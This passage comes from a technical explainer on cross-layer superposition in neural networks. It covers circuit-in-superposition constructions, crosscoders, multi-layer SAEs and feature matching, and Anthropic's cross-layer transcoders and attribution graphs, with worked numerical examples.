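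The number of neurons required grows much more slowly than the number of pairs. If each feature starts with its own input, the width needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of *m*. If the inputs are in superposition, the width grows roughly as the square root of *m*. These results hold for very large networks and may not be useful at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features, the logarithmic factor in the first case, log₂⁸ *m*, is about 25 billion. The width is also proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the largest error allowed, so reducing the error to 0.1 multiplies the width by 100. Taken at face value, the network would then need more neurons than the obvious method.

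In September 2024 a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, used this network to construct a clear case of cross-layer superposition. The commenter divided a deep model's residual stream into two parts at right angles to each other, one for the input features and one for the ANDs, and put each of the network's neurons in a randomly chosen MLP layer. Every neuron reads from the first part and writes to the second, so no layer's output can affect another layer's input. The layers therefore meet the condition for acting exactly as one wide layer, and the model computes all the ANDs just as the original network did.

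This meets both conditions for superposition across layers, because each AND depends on neurons in many layers and each layer contributes to many ANDs. The error in a single layer can be much larger than the error in the average over all layers. If the 20 neurons in the example are spread evenly over ten layers, the two neurons in one layer still average 1 for a French legal text. But in the layer with the neuron connected to "recipe", a French recipe gives 0.5, compared with 0.05 for all 20.

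The commenter expected that a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream before the construction's last layer would probably show "a bunch of half-computed nonsense". After that layer, the stream contains all the finished ANDs, and a later layer or an autoencoder can read them. The construction therefore hides how the model computes the ANDs, but it hides the results only until the last layer.

Reading an AND from a combination of neurons in many layers would not show that a model uses this method. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable with a suitable readout. An AND can therefore be readable even in a layer that has learned nothing, so an investigator also needs to show that the rest of the model depends on it, for example by changing it and observing the effect on the output.

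### Packing many circuits into one deep network

*Circuits in Superposition*, a 2024 post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, extended the idea from ANDs to small networks, or circuits, that can each perform any task. A large network can contain many of these circuits if only a few are in use on any one input. Several neurons in the large network represent each neuron of a circuit, and averaging them recovers its value. The number of circuits that fit depends on how many parameters the large network has, not on how many neurons it has.

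The first post underestimated how quickly errors accumulate over several layers. A 2025 sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrected the construction. If the large network has *D* neurons per layer, each circuit has *d*, and at most *z* circuits are active at once, the number of circuits that fit is roughly

*D*²/(*z*²*d*²),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Suppose the layers have 10,000 neurons, each circuit needs 10, and three circuits are active at a time. The formula gives about 110,000 circuits, whereas only 1,000 could fit if each had its own neurons. The advantage shrinks as more circuits become active, and at about 32 active circuits it has gone.

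Storing features is much easier than computing with them, because the number a layer can hold grows exponentially with *D*. The difference comes from noise that appears only when a network computes in superposition over several layers. Active circuits leak some of their signal into inactive circuits that share their neurons, and the leaked signal returns to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. With the best choice of input encoding, this noise first appears in the second layer, so a toy model with a single computational layer does not have it. The error in active circuits then grows with the square root of the number of further layers.

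The construction limits the noise by allowing any two circuits to share at most one neuron. If each circuit neuron has *S* copies, another circuit can disturb at most one of them, and averaging the copies divides the disturbance by *S*. More copies reduce the disturbance further but leave room for fewer circuits. In the example above, the sharing rule allows at most 33,300 circuits with six copies of each neuron, and about 7,600 with twelve. A follow-up from December 2025, *Rotations in Superposition*, describes a working, hand-built network in which six pairs of neurons represent the signal that a circuit is on. At that network's size, more copies would have broken the sharing rule.

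The calculation also assumes that inactive circuits output exactly zero and can tolerate small amounts of noise, and that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. According to the second post, the zero outputs and uncorrelated weights are simplifications that a more complicated construction could avoid.

Both constructions put each step of a circuit in the corresponding layer of the large network, so they show how many circuits can share the neurons within each layer. The first post says this alignment is only for convenience. If the large network has more layers than the circuits need, neurons from several layers could represent one circuit neuron, which the post says could be called cross-layer superposition. The corrected calculation doesn't cover this case, because it uses a network without a residual stream, where each layer can read only the output of the layer before it.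 According to the sequel, the results should extend to networks with residual streams, but with a different way of embedding the circuits.

Together with the argument about wide layers, these results give a rough picture of what a deep model could do. A 16-layer transformer running many four-step circuits could use four layers for each step. Each group of layers would act as one wide layer containing parts of many circuits, and each step's result would be complete in the residual stream only at the end of its group.

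### Reading one layer out of sixteen

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 64 neurons contribute to one feature. Each neuron adds one unit of signal when the feature is present. Whether or not it is present, each neuron also adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which represents interference from other features.

Signal grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but independent noise grows only with the square root of that number. Together, 64 neurons give a signal of 64 and noise of 8, for a ratio of 8. If they are spread evenly over 16 layers, each layer has four neurons, with a signal of 4 and noise of 2, so the ratio in each layer is only 2. In general, spreading a feature evenly over *L* layers reduces the ratio in each layer by a factor of √*L*.

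Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution and an inspector reports the feature whenever the total is more than half its expected value. The inspector is wrong about once in 30,000 inputs when using all 64 neurons, but about 16% of the time when using one layer. If the feature is present on 1% of inputs, just one in twenty of the single-layer reports is correct, compared with more than 99% of those based on all 64 neurons.

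The residual stream adds up the contributions, so the rest of the model doesn't have this problem. The ratio in the stream is 2 after the first of these layers, 4 after the fourth, and 8 after the sixteenth. A later layer can then use the feature reliably, even though no single layer's contribution is reliable.

An inspector who already knows which feature to look for can also detect a layer's contribution much more reliably by averaging over many examples. With 100 examples that contain the feature and 100 that don't, the average difference in one layer's output is still 4, but the uncertainty in that average is only about 0.28, so the layer's contribution is clear. The inspector still can't read the feature reliably on any one input. Finding a feature that nobody has thought to test for is much harder, and is the usual reason for training a sparse autoencoder.

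The advantage of combining layers depends on the noise being independent. If the noise in every pair of neurons had a correlation of 0.1, the ratio for all 64 neurons would fall from 8 to about 3.0, while the ratio for one layer would fall only from 2 to about 1.8. An uneven division of neurons among layers also matters, because a layer with 16 of the 64 neurons would have a ratio of 4 under the original assumptions.

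Some evidence suggests that layers in language models average out each other's errors. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that in Pythia-410m, a small open model, the middle layers each changed the residual stream by a similar small angle for 99.6% of tokens. Neighboring layers' changes were only weakly correlated. Using about 200 data points from the Chinchilla family of models, they also estimated that the part of the loss that depends on depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Averaging would produce this pattern, because the mean square of the average of *n* independent errors is 1/*n* that of a single error.

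Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers probably act as an ensemble, in which each layer makes a similar contribution with a different error. This fits the assumptions of the illustration fairly well, but the study measured whole layers, not individual features. If every layer makes its own rough version of the same correction, the layers are partly redundant. This would count as superposition only if their neurons also served other features.

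### What a limit on each layer rules out

Suppose a rule allows at most four active neurons in each of 16 MLP layers. The model can still spread one feature across 64 neurons by using four in each layer. The rule limits how much computation one layer can do on an input and leaves only a few active neurons per layer to inspect. It doesn't ensure that any of those neurons has a meaning of its own, or that a step of the computation begins and ends in the same layer.

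In this example, spreading the computation uses every active neuron the rule allows in all 16 layers, leaving none for other features on the same input. If the rule allowed 40 active neurons per layer, the feature would use a tenth of them, and spreading would be much more practical.

Whether a computation spreads across layers also depends on the form of the constraint. A fixed limit per layer, as above, can make spreading the only option. A penalty on the total number of active neurons in the model is neutral, because it is the same wherever the neurons are. If the penalty is the square of the number in each layer, it is 4,096 for 64 neurons in one layer but only 256 for four in each of 16 layers, so training would favor spreading. Raising the number in each layer to the power 0.6, as Mathwin and colleagues did with attention gates, gives penalties of about 12 and 37 instead. This favors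 keeping the neurons together, although a strong enough reason to spread could still outweigh it. Later attempts to build readable models with sparse weights or sparse attention also limit connections, and the form of those limits could likewise affect spreading.

A model's depth also limits how many layers can share a step. Layers can share a step only if its inputs are in the residual stream before the first of them and no other computation needs the result until after the last. A 16-layer model can use four layers for each of four successive steps, but if a computation needs 16 successive steps, every layer has to complete one. A longer chain of reasoning within a single pass therefore has fewer layers available for each step and must leave more finished intermediate results in the stream.

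The size of the stream is another restriction. Several layers may have many more neurons in total than one layer, but they still have to deliver their results through the same stream, which has a fixed number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues argue that adding up the widths of several layers doesn't give their combined capacity, because the layers depend on one another. A theory would also have to distinguish between what an outside observer can read from all the layers at once and what the model itself can read from the stream.

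None of this shows that training would produce a shared computation, and the evidence from small networks depends on the loss function. Shi and colleagues review a dispute that began when Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network seemed to do better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that this advantage came from an unintended mixing of the features in the task and disappeared when they removed the mixing.

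Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, repeated the task without the mixing. With squared error, the network handled only half of the 100 features. When they raised the errors to a power higher than 2, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network spread its errors evenly over all 100. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation pattern to the neurons of a second feature, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

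Training can therefore find a shared computation when the loss heavily penalizes ignoring features entirely. Language models train on cross-entropy. In the example with A, B, C and D, that loss was also lower when the network covered more features ambiguously than when it handled one perfectly. But these networks had a single layer of neurons, so training could share a computation only within that layer, not across layers. The LessWrong commenter thought the most convincing evidence from a real network would be a circuit with sparsely active variables or operations that nobody could locate in any single MLP layer.

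## October 2024: one dictionary for all layers

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that takes in the activations of many layers and describes them with one list of features. They reasoned that if neighboring layers are almost parallel branches, researchers should train one dictionary on them together, as they already did for networks with literal parallel branches. Their report was preliminary, like the notes on attention heads.

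### How a crosscoder works

Let *a*ₗ be the activation vector at layer *l*. The encoder multiplies each layer's vector by a matrix of its own, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a ReLU:

**f** = ReLU(Σₗ *E*ₗ*a*ₗ + *b*).

The result is a list of feature strengths, and each token position has only one such list for the whole model. To reconstruct layer *l*, the crosscoder multiplies this list by a second matrix, which also belongs to that layer, and adds another constant:

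*â*ₗ = *D*ₗ**f** + *c*ₗ.

Each feature therefore has one strength but a separate direction vector in every layer. The vector's length, called the decoder norm, shows how strongly the feature appears in that layer, and a norm of zero means the feature plays no part there.

The earlier example of recipes, contracts and obituaries shows how this could expose a shared computation. Each formula that distinguished the three kinds of text applied a ReLU to a weighted sum of two activations, one from layer 5 and one from layer 6, plus a constant. A crosscoder's encoder has this form. If the decoder writes the recipe feature to both layers, the contract feature to layer 5 and the obituary feature to layer 6, it recovers both activations exactly.

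Training minimizes the squared error in all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

Σₗ ‖*a*ₗ − *â*ₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (Σₗ ‖*d*ᵢₗ‖).

Here *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, *d*ᵢₗ is its direction in layer *l*, and λ sets how much sparsity counts. The penalty multiplies each strength by the decoder norms, which are the lengths of the feature's directions. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making the features sparser, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening all the directions. An ordinary SAE usually prevents this by fixing every direction at length 1, as Barez and colleagues explain, but a crosscoder needs lengths that can differ between layers.

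The penalty adds up a feature's norms from all the layers. An alternative is to join the feature's directions into one long vector and use its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared norms. With λ set to 1, a feature with strength 1 and a norm of 1 in each of 18 layers has a penalty of 18 with the sum but only about 4.2 with the square root. Eighteen separate SAEs would have a total penalty of 18 for the same feature, so the square root would lower the crosscoder's penalty just for spreading features over layers, and its loss would no longer be comparable with theirs. Lindsey and colleagues also found the sum better at finding features that are specific to one layer, or to one model when a crosscoder covers two. The square root, however, gives a better trade-off between error and the number of active features in the whole model.

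The sum has a drawback for finding shared computation. On a recipe, the recipe feature has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A simpler crosscoder could have two features, one for each unit. Both would be active on a recipe, for a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. This crosscoder would reconstruct the activations equally well, and both versions have a penalty of 1 on a contract or an obituary. The loss is therefore no lower with three meaningful features than with two ambiguous ones. With the square root, the recipe feature's penalty would be about 1.41, so training would favor it. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments.

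Replacing a feature that spans several layers with single-layer copies of the same strength generally leaves this loss unchanged. The single feature uses fewer dictionary entries, and far fewer if it persists through 18 layers, but the recipe example needs more. A shared feature can still reduce the error when each layer's part is noisy, as in the example of 64 neurons over 16 layers, because the encoder can add up the evidence from all of them.

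### Acausal and causal versions

The basic crosscoder is acausal, which means it reads all the layers and reconstructs them all. A feature's strength can depend on layer 16 even when the decoder uses it to reconstruct layer 3. The transformer computes layer 3 before layer 16, so such a feature may describe what is in layer 3 but can't be a step in computing it.

In the weakly causal version that Lindsey and colleagues tested, each feature's encoder reads only one layer, and its decoder reconstructs that layer and all later ones. In a strictly causal version, a feature predicts only what the model computes after the activations the feature reads. Their main example of a strictly causal version is the cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

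Causal crosscoders can make circuits much shorter. Suppose a feature in layer 10 depends on one that the model computed in layer 1. If each layer has its own SAE, an investigator has to trace the connection through a copy of the earlier feature in every layer between them. A causal crosscoder can represent those copies as a single feature that extends to layer 10, so the investigator can trace the connection directly back to layer 1.

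Lindsey and colleagues found both causal versions helpful for this, but warned that the resulting causal account probably differs from the model's actual mechanism. For example, if layer 5 erased a feature and layer 6 wrote it again, a direct link from layer 1 to layer 10 would leave out both steps. They had not yet settled how to check such accounts.

Strictly causal crosscoders also can't reproduce what attention does, because they work on one token position and attention brings in information from others. The team considered recording where each head attends on a given prompt and holding that fixed. The information the heads copy is then a linear function of the residual stream, so only the MLP layers need a dictionary.

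### One crosscoder against 18 autoencoders

To test whether a crosscoder could detect structure across layers, the team trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model. For comparison, they trained a separate SAE on each layer. They rescaled the activations so that every layer counted about equally, and chose the best dictionary size for each amount of training compute.

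A crosscoder feature takes more compute to train than an SAE feature because it has encoder and decoder weights for every layer. Training a crosscoder with 100,000 features takes about as much compute as training 18 SAEs with 100,000 features each, or 1.8 million in total. For the same total number of features, a crosscoder takes about 18 times as much compute as the SAEs.

The comparison came out differently depending on what the team held fixed:

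- With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss.
- To reach the same loss, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute, at least with large budgets.
- When the team counted active features over the whole model, the crosscoder needed far fewer for a given reconstruction error.

Persistence alone could produce the third result, which looks the most impressive. Suppose the first layer writes 50 features and the other 17 layers leave them unchanged. The 18 SAEs would have 50 × 18 = 900 active features between them and the crosscoder would have 50, even though no two layers shared any computation.

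Lindsey and colleagues concluded that much of the structure in different layers is redundant, in the sense that it is linearly correlated. They noted that grouping similar SAE features after training might in theory achieve the same thing as using one dictionary for all layers. This may be difficult in practice, partly because chance affects which features each SAE learns.

They also tried designs that needed less compute. In one, each feature covered only a window of *K* neighboring layers. The loss fell fairly steadily as the window grew from separate SAEs (*K* = 1) to the full crosscoder, so no window size stood out as the best compromise. If most features lasted about five layers, one would expect the loss to fall quickly until *K* reached five and then level off. A crosscoder with windows did about as well as a smaller full crosscoder that used the same compute.

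The weakly causal version used compute more efficiently than the full crosscoder but less efficiently than the SAEs, although the team thought a better implementation might beat the SAEs. It needed three to four times as many features as the full crosscoder. This might mean that one layer often doesn't contain enough information to determine a feature's strength. That would happen if several layers computed the feature together, or if attention heads in later layers brought in new information from earlier in the text.

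### How features spread and change direction

For 50 randomly chosen features, the team plotted the decoder norm in each layer. Most features had their largest norm in one layer and smaller norms in the layers before and after it. Some disappeared abruptly, but many faded gradually and still had a substantial norm in most or all layers. A large decoder norm shows that a feature helps to reconstruct a layer, but not that the feature's activation depends on that layer. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) found that a feature's activation typically depends on only about two layers.

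A feature's directions in different layers were much more alike than chance would explain, but most features still changed direction substantially, even across layers where the norm stayed high. A few features lasted through the whole model while their directions changed rapidly.

This drift is evidence against pure persistence. Layers only add to the residual stream, and a neuron always writes in the same direction, so a feature that one layer wrote would keep its direction if no later layer added to it. If the direction changes, later layers must be writing something that correlates with the feature.

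The features an MLP layer writes could be quite simple. The team trained another crosscoder whose features read the residual stream just before an MLP layer and reconstruct both that vector and the layer's output. The features fell into three clear groups: input only, output only, and both. The layer seems to have newly computed the output-only features. One of these was active on words such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional", and each of its inputs responded to certain words of this kind in certain contexts.

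Features in both groups often had quite different directions in the input and the output. The team thought that MLP layers pass on many features without really transforming them, but along a new direction. Suppose a feature starts with length 1, and a later layer adds half a unit at right angles to it. The total now points 27 degrees away from the original direction. If another layer adds half a unit in the same direction as the previous addition, the angle grows to 45 degrees, even though only the first layer detected the feature.

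### Why the residual stream can't settle the question

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that the gradual formation of features fits both amplification and cross-layer superposition. More data of the same kind would not have helped much to distinguish the two explanations.

Suppose that layers 4 to 7 each detect a feature independently and add one unit of it to the residual stream. Its strength after these layers is 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. The strengths would be the same if layer 4 detected the feature and added one unit, and each of the next three layers added another in response to the feature already in the residual stream. Training on the residual stream would give the same crosscoder in both cases, because the activations are the same.

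The deletion test described earlier would distinguish them. Without layer 4's contribution, the final strength would be 3 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Errors in the activations might also help distinguish independent detection from amplification. Errors from independent detections partly average out, whereas simple amplification multiplies the first layer's error along with its signal. But this is unreliable, because an amplifying layer could ignore small values and so remove some of the error.

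A dictionary trained on the residual stream at several layers will find features that persist across layers, whether or not any layers share a computation, because describing a recurring feature once is the easiest way to save space.

The overlap between layers is large. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used only a matrix and a constant to predict the activations at selected layers of Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B from those at the previous selected layer. The prediction explained a large fraction of the variance, though less when the layers were farther apart. They then trained each later SAE only on what the prediction had missed.

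In Pythia, these SAEs reconstructed 78–86% of the variance in the original activations, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs. But they preserved the model's predictions better when the team replaced the activations at all four selected layers with reconstructions of the clean activations. This suggests that much of what an ordinary SAE reconstructs at a later layer is information an earlier one could already have supplied.

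However, subtracting the predictable part doesn't isolate shared computation. In the recipe example, suppose that all three kinds of text are equally rare. Layer 6's unit is then active half the time when layer 5's unit is active, and almost never otherwise. Subtracting a linear prediction would therefore remove part of what layer 6 itself computed.

Another option is to train a crosscoder on each MLP layer's output instead of the residual stream. This eliminates simple persistence, because a layer that leaves a feature unchanged outputs nothing for it, but amplification would still look like joint computation.

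Some later descriptions of crosscoders go beyond this evidence. A table in the survey by Barez and colleagues lists "resolves cross-layer superposition" as one reason to use crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, and heavy compute requirements as a drawback. The 18-layer experiment showed that a crosscoder can describe many layers compactly, but it didn't establish that the model had any cross-layer superposition to resolve.

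A list of features also doesn't show how the model computes them. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) examines an acausal crosscoder covering 17 places in a small story-writing model. At a typical neuron, the most influential feature accounted for only about 30% of the features' total influence. When the team kept only that feature at each neuron in the middle layer, they retained about 10% of the performance that the full set of features recovered. An explanation of such a layer would have to describe how the features combine, which a crosscoder alone doesn't do.

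### Other ways to follow a feature through the layers

Other researchers also tried to connect features across layers in 2024, but they defined "the same feature" differently. For a crosscoder, a feature is the same in two layers if a single activation strength describes it in both, even if its direction differs. An older approach requires the direction to be the same. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) proposes a single dictionary for the outputs of all of a transformer's layers, and Lindsey and colleagues believed it was the first work to track features across layers without choosing the features in advance.

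The multi-layer SAE in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* also uses the same set of directions for every layer. It treats each layer's activation vector as a separate training example, so a model with 24 layers provides 24 examples for every token. Unlike a crosscoder, it gives each feature a separate strength in every layer, which shows the layers in which the feature is active.

Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but on a single prompt, most were active at only one. The team had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. Instead, a feature might be active only in layer 4 on half of its tokens and only in layer 10 on the other half. The variance of its layer number would then be 9 over all tokens but zero for each token. In the tested models, the variance for a single token was only about 1–10% of a feature's overall variance.

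Drift could explain this result. If a feature changes direction as it passes through the model, one dictionary entry will fit it in early layers and another in later ones. The team tried to correct for drift with the tuned lens, a set of learned maps that translate each layer's activations into the final layer's coordinates. Features then spread over more layers on a single token, but the overall result changed little. The team still considered drift a significant obstacle to finding meaningful variables with SAEs.

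They had started with a design that joined all the layers' activations into one long vector, much as a crosscoder does, and thought it might suit cross-layer superposition better. They dropped it because a single list of strengths can't show how information moves from layer to layer. They also doubted that one list made sense for both early layers, which mostly represent the current token, and later layers, which represent more of its context.

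A third approach is to train a separate SAE for each layer and match their features afterwards. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared when features in neighboring layers of GPT-2 small were active over 10 million tokens. They counted a feature as passed through if its activity correlated at 0.95 or higher with that of a feature in the next layer. One chain of features related to panic ran from the first layer to the sixth. But at each layer, more than half of the features had no match this close, and in later layers the proportion rose to 80%.

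Some new features looked like logical combinations of earlier ones. A feature for Estonia was active almost only when two features in the previous layer were both active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. The three features would form a multi-step circuit if the earlier two cause the later one. Correlation can't establish that, and when the team deleted earlier features, the effects on later ones only weakly matched the correlations.

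In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) matched features without running any text through the model. They paired every feature in one layer of Gemma 2 with exactly one in another so that the SAE weights were as similar as possible overall. They first rescaled each feature's weights by its activation threshold, because both activations and thresholds are larger in later layers.

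They checked the pairs by having a language model compare written descriptions of the two features. The meanings of features from layers 10, 12 and 20 stayed noticeably similar for about five layers. Before layer 10, hardly any pairs had the same meaning. The team attributed this mainly to differences in sparsity between the SAEs for these layers, with L0 ranging from 59 to 141 in the first five layers. One-to-one matching also gives every feature a partner even if it has no real counterpart, and it can't link a feature to two others that combine into it.

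The four approaches would treat a drifting feature differently:

| Approach | What counts as the same feature | A feature whose direction drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | One strength describes it in all layers | Can remain one feature |
| Multi-layer SAE | It has the same direction in all layers | Tends to split into several |
| Matching by activity | It is active on nearly the same tokens | Can remain matched |
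| Matching by weights | Its SAE weights are similar | Becomes harder to match |

Matching also has trouble when each layer contains only part of a feature. Suppose that recipes, contracts and obituaries each make up 1% of texts and never occur together. The activations of the two units in layers 5 and 6 then have a correlation of only about 0.49, so matching with a threshold of 0.95 would treat them as unrelated. Matching by weights would pair them only if their weights happened to be similar, and even then it would not identify recipes as what they share. A multi-layer SAE encodes each layer's vector separately, so it can't combine the two units' outputs if it receives only what each layer writes. Of these four methods, only the crosscoder has an encoder that could combine them into a recipe feature.

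## 2025: two ways to take all the layers apart at once

In 2025, researchers published two methods for dividing a whole network's computation into parts that can span several layers. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a sparse dictionary that imitates all of a model's MLP layers together. Parameter decomposition, which began at Apollo Research, splits a model's weights into pieces that add up to the originals.

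### How a cross-layer transcoder works

Each feature in a CLT reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, compute the strengths of the features that read at layer *l* as

*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ*x*ₗ).

Here *x*ₗ is the residual stream and *E*ₗ is the encoder matrix for that layer. JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold and replaces the rest with zero. To predict the MLP output at layer *l*, the CLT adds up what the features from that layer and all earlier ones write there:

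*ŷ*ₗ = *D*₁ₗ*a*₁ + *D*₂ₗ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₗₗ*a*ₗ.

A CLT has a separate decoder matrix for every pair of layers, so it needs 136 of them for a 16-layer model, whereas per-layer transcoders need 16.

Training minimizes the squared error in all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

Σₗ ‖*y*ₗ − *ŷ*ₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(*c* ‖**d**ᵢ‖ *a*ᵢ).

The vector **d**ᵢ is all of feature *i*'s decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and *c* are constants. Lindsey and colleagues had considered penalizing the length of this joined vector in their crosscoders but used the plain sum instead.

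This choice strongly encourages a CLT to merge repeated features. Suppose four layers each write the same feature with length 1 and strength 1. If *c* is 1 and we leave out λ, a single feature that writes to all four layers has a joined vector of length 2, so its penalty is tanh 2, or about 0.96. Four single-layer features have a total penalty of 4 tanh 1, or about 3.05. Since tanh never exceeds 1, a strongly active feature has about the same penalty whether it writes to one layer or ten.

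A CLT could therefore recover the recipe feature from the earlier example, in which units in layers 5 and 6 are both active on recipes. One recipe feature that writes to both layers has a penalty of about 0.89, compared with 1.52 for two features that each cover one unit. This works only if the residual stream at layer 5 contains enough information to identify a recipe, because the feature can't read anything added later.

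Merging has the same advantage if layer 6 only amplifies what layer 5 wrote. Amplification could therefore explain why a CLT feature writes to many layers, though simple persistence could not. The same is true of a crosscoder trained on MLP outputs.

### Collapsing a chain of repeated features

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the merging with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which a model should complete with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, they found a path of length 7 of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT reduced this path to features in layer 1.

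A shorter path is easier to find as well as to read. If one of seven per-layer transcoders has no Copenhagen feature, an investigator can't trace the chain past that layer to the word in the prompt. Such a break is less likely with a CLT, which doesn't need to learn the same feature seven times.

The CLT can also remove interactions that matter. In the per-layer version, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other through later layers. The CLT's version does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT would be unfaithful here if the original model works like the per-layer version. This is an early form of the criticism that CLTs skip intermediate steps.

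Merged features also complicate experiments. Suppose layer 6 amplifies what layer 5 writes, and a CLT feature writes one unit to each layer. If a researcher adds both units, layer 6 also responds to the one added at layer 5, so layer 6's contribution counts twice. The team avoids this by fixing the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers and letting only later layers respond.

### From a dictionary to a graph

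To build what the team calls the replacement model, they substitute the CLT's predictions for all the MLP outputs. The attention layers run as usual. The CLT's errors can accumulate because errors in earlier layers alter the inputs to later ones.

The largest CLT for the team's 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out the easy tokens probably lowered this figure, while leaving out the original model's mistakes may have raised it.

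To study a particular prompt, the researchers make a closer copy called the local replacement model. At each layer and token position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values in the original model. The corrections guarantee that the copy reproduces the original output exactly, so the match doesn't show that the features work the way the model does.

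Once these parts are frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier ones. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between nodes. The nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the possible next tokens, and the CLT's reconstruction errors.

Each arrow in the graph adds up the effects of what a feature writes to several layers. Suppose a "French" feature with strength 2 writes to layers 5 and 6. For each unit of the French feature's strength, a feature in layer 9 receives 0.5 from what it writes to layer 5 and 0.25 from what it writes to layer 6. The arrow between the two features then has a value of 2 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.5. The graph shows only this total, but the amount written to each layer can still be read from the French feature's separate decoders.

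Graphs for even short prompts can have millions of arrows. The team removes the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the behavior. They then group similar features by hand. For example, three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts become one group if all that matters is that the word begins with "D". None of the automatic grouping methods they tried was good enough for every explanation they wanted to give.

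### An intermediate step that a CLT has to keep

One of the graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. Some features track the last digits and indicate that the sum of 6 and 9 ends in 5. Others track the approximate size of the numbers. Later features combine the two results to get 95. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9 in the last place. The team cautioned against overinterpreting this result, because suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 and 6 in the last place would give 92.

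A feature can't recognize a sum directly from the two numbers. Its input, before the threshold, is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second, or *p*(*a*) + *q*(*b*). It follows that

[*p*(1) + *q*(4)] + [*p*(2) + *q*(3)] = [*p*(1) + *q*(3)] + [*p*(2) + *q*(4)].

A "sum is 5" feature would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both brackets on the left would have to exceed the threshold. At least one bracket on the right would then exceed it too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model needs an intermediate step, such as a feature for a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9.

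A CLT can therefore shorten a chain of Copenhagen features, because a single threshold can do the same job. But it can't shorten every multi-step circuit this way. If it has no feature for a necessary intermediate result, an error node has to supply it.

The team also tested the graphs more generally by deleting features from the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of deleting the first feature. When the team made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, the results were reasonably similar one layer later but became much less similar over many layers.

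Some parts of the computation are missing from the graphs:

- The graphs show what attention heads copy between positions, but not why the heads look where they do.
- Error nodes have no inputs, so an investigator can't trace them back. When the team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the source of the model's refusal remained hidden.
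- Inactive features don't appear. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that features for familiar names switch off, so explaining an answer may require knowing why a feature was not active.

### The comparison with per-layer transcoders

The team compared a CLT with per-layer transcoders that had the same total of 10 million features. For one example prompt, the average path length from the prompt to the output was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

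They used two scores to measure how much the errors left unexplained. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to each node that comes from features or tokens and not from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that an investigator can trace all the way back to the prompt without meeting an error. In another example, the results were:

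| | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

A rough calculation suggests that the large difference in the second row comes mainly from the shorter paths. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, a path of 2.3 steps keeps 0.8^2.3, or about 60%. With 78% per step and 3.7 steps, the figure is about 40%. These are close to the measured scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. The CLT seems to explain each step only slightly better, but its paths have fewer steps at which influence can be lost.

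For the same number of features, a CLT has many more decoder weights and takes more compute to train, but it needs fewer features to reach a given level of performance. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal compute, the CLT was better on some measures and about the same on others.

### CLTs on other models

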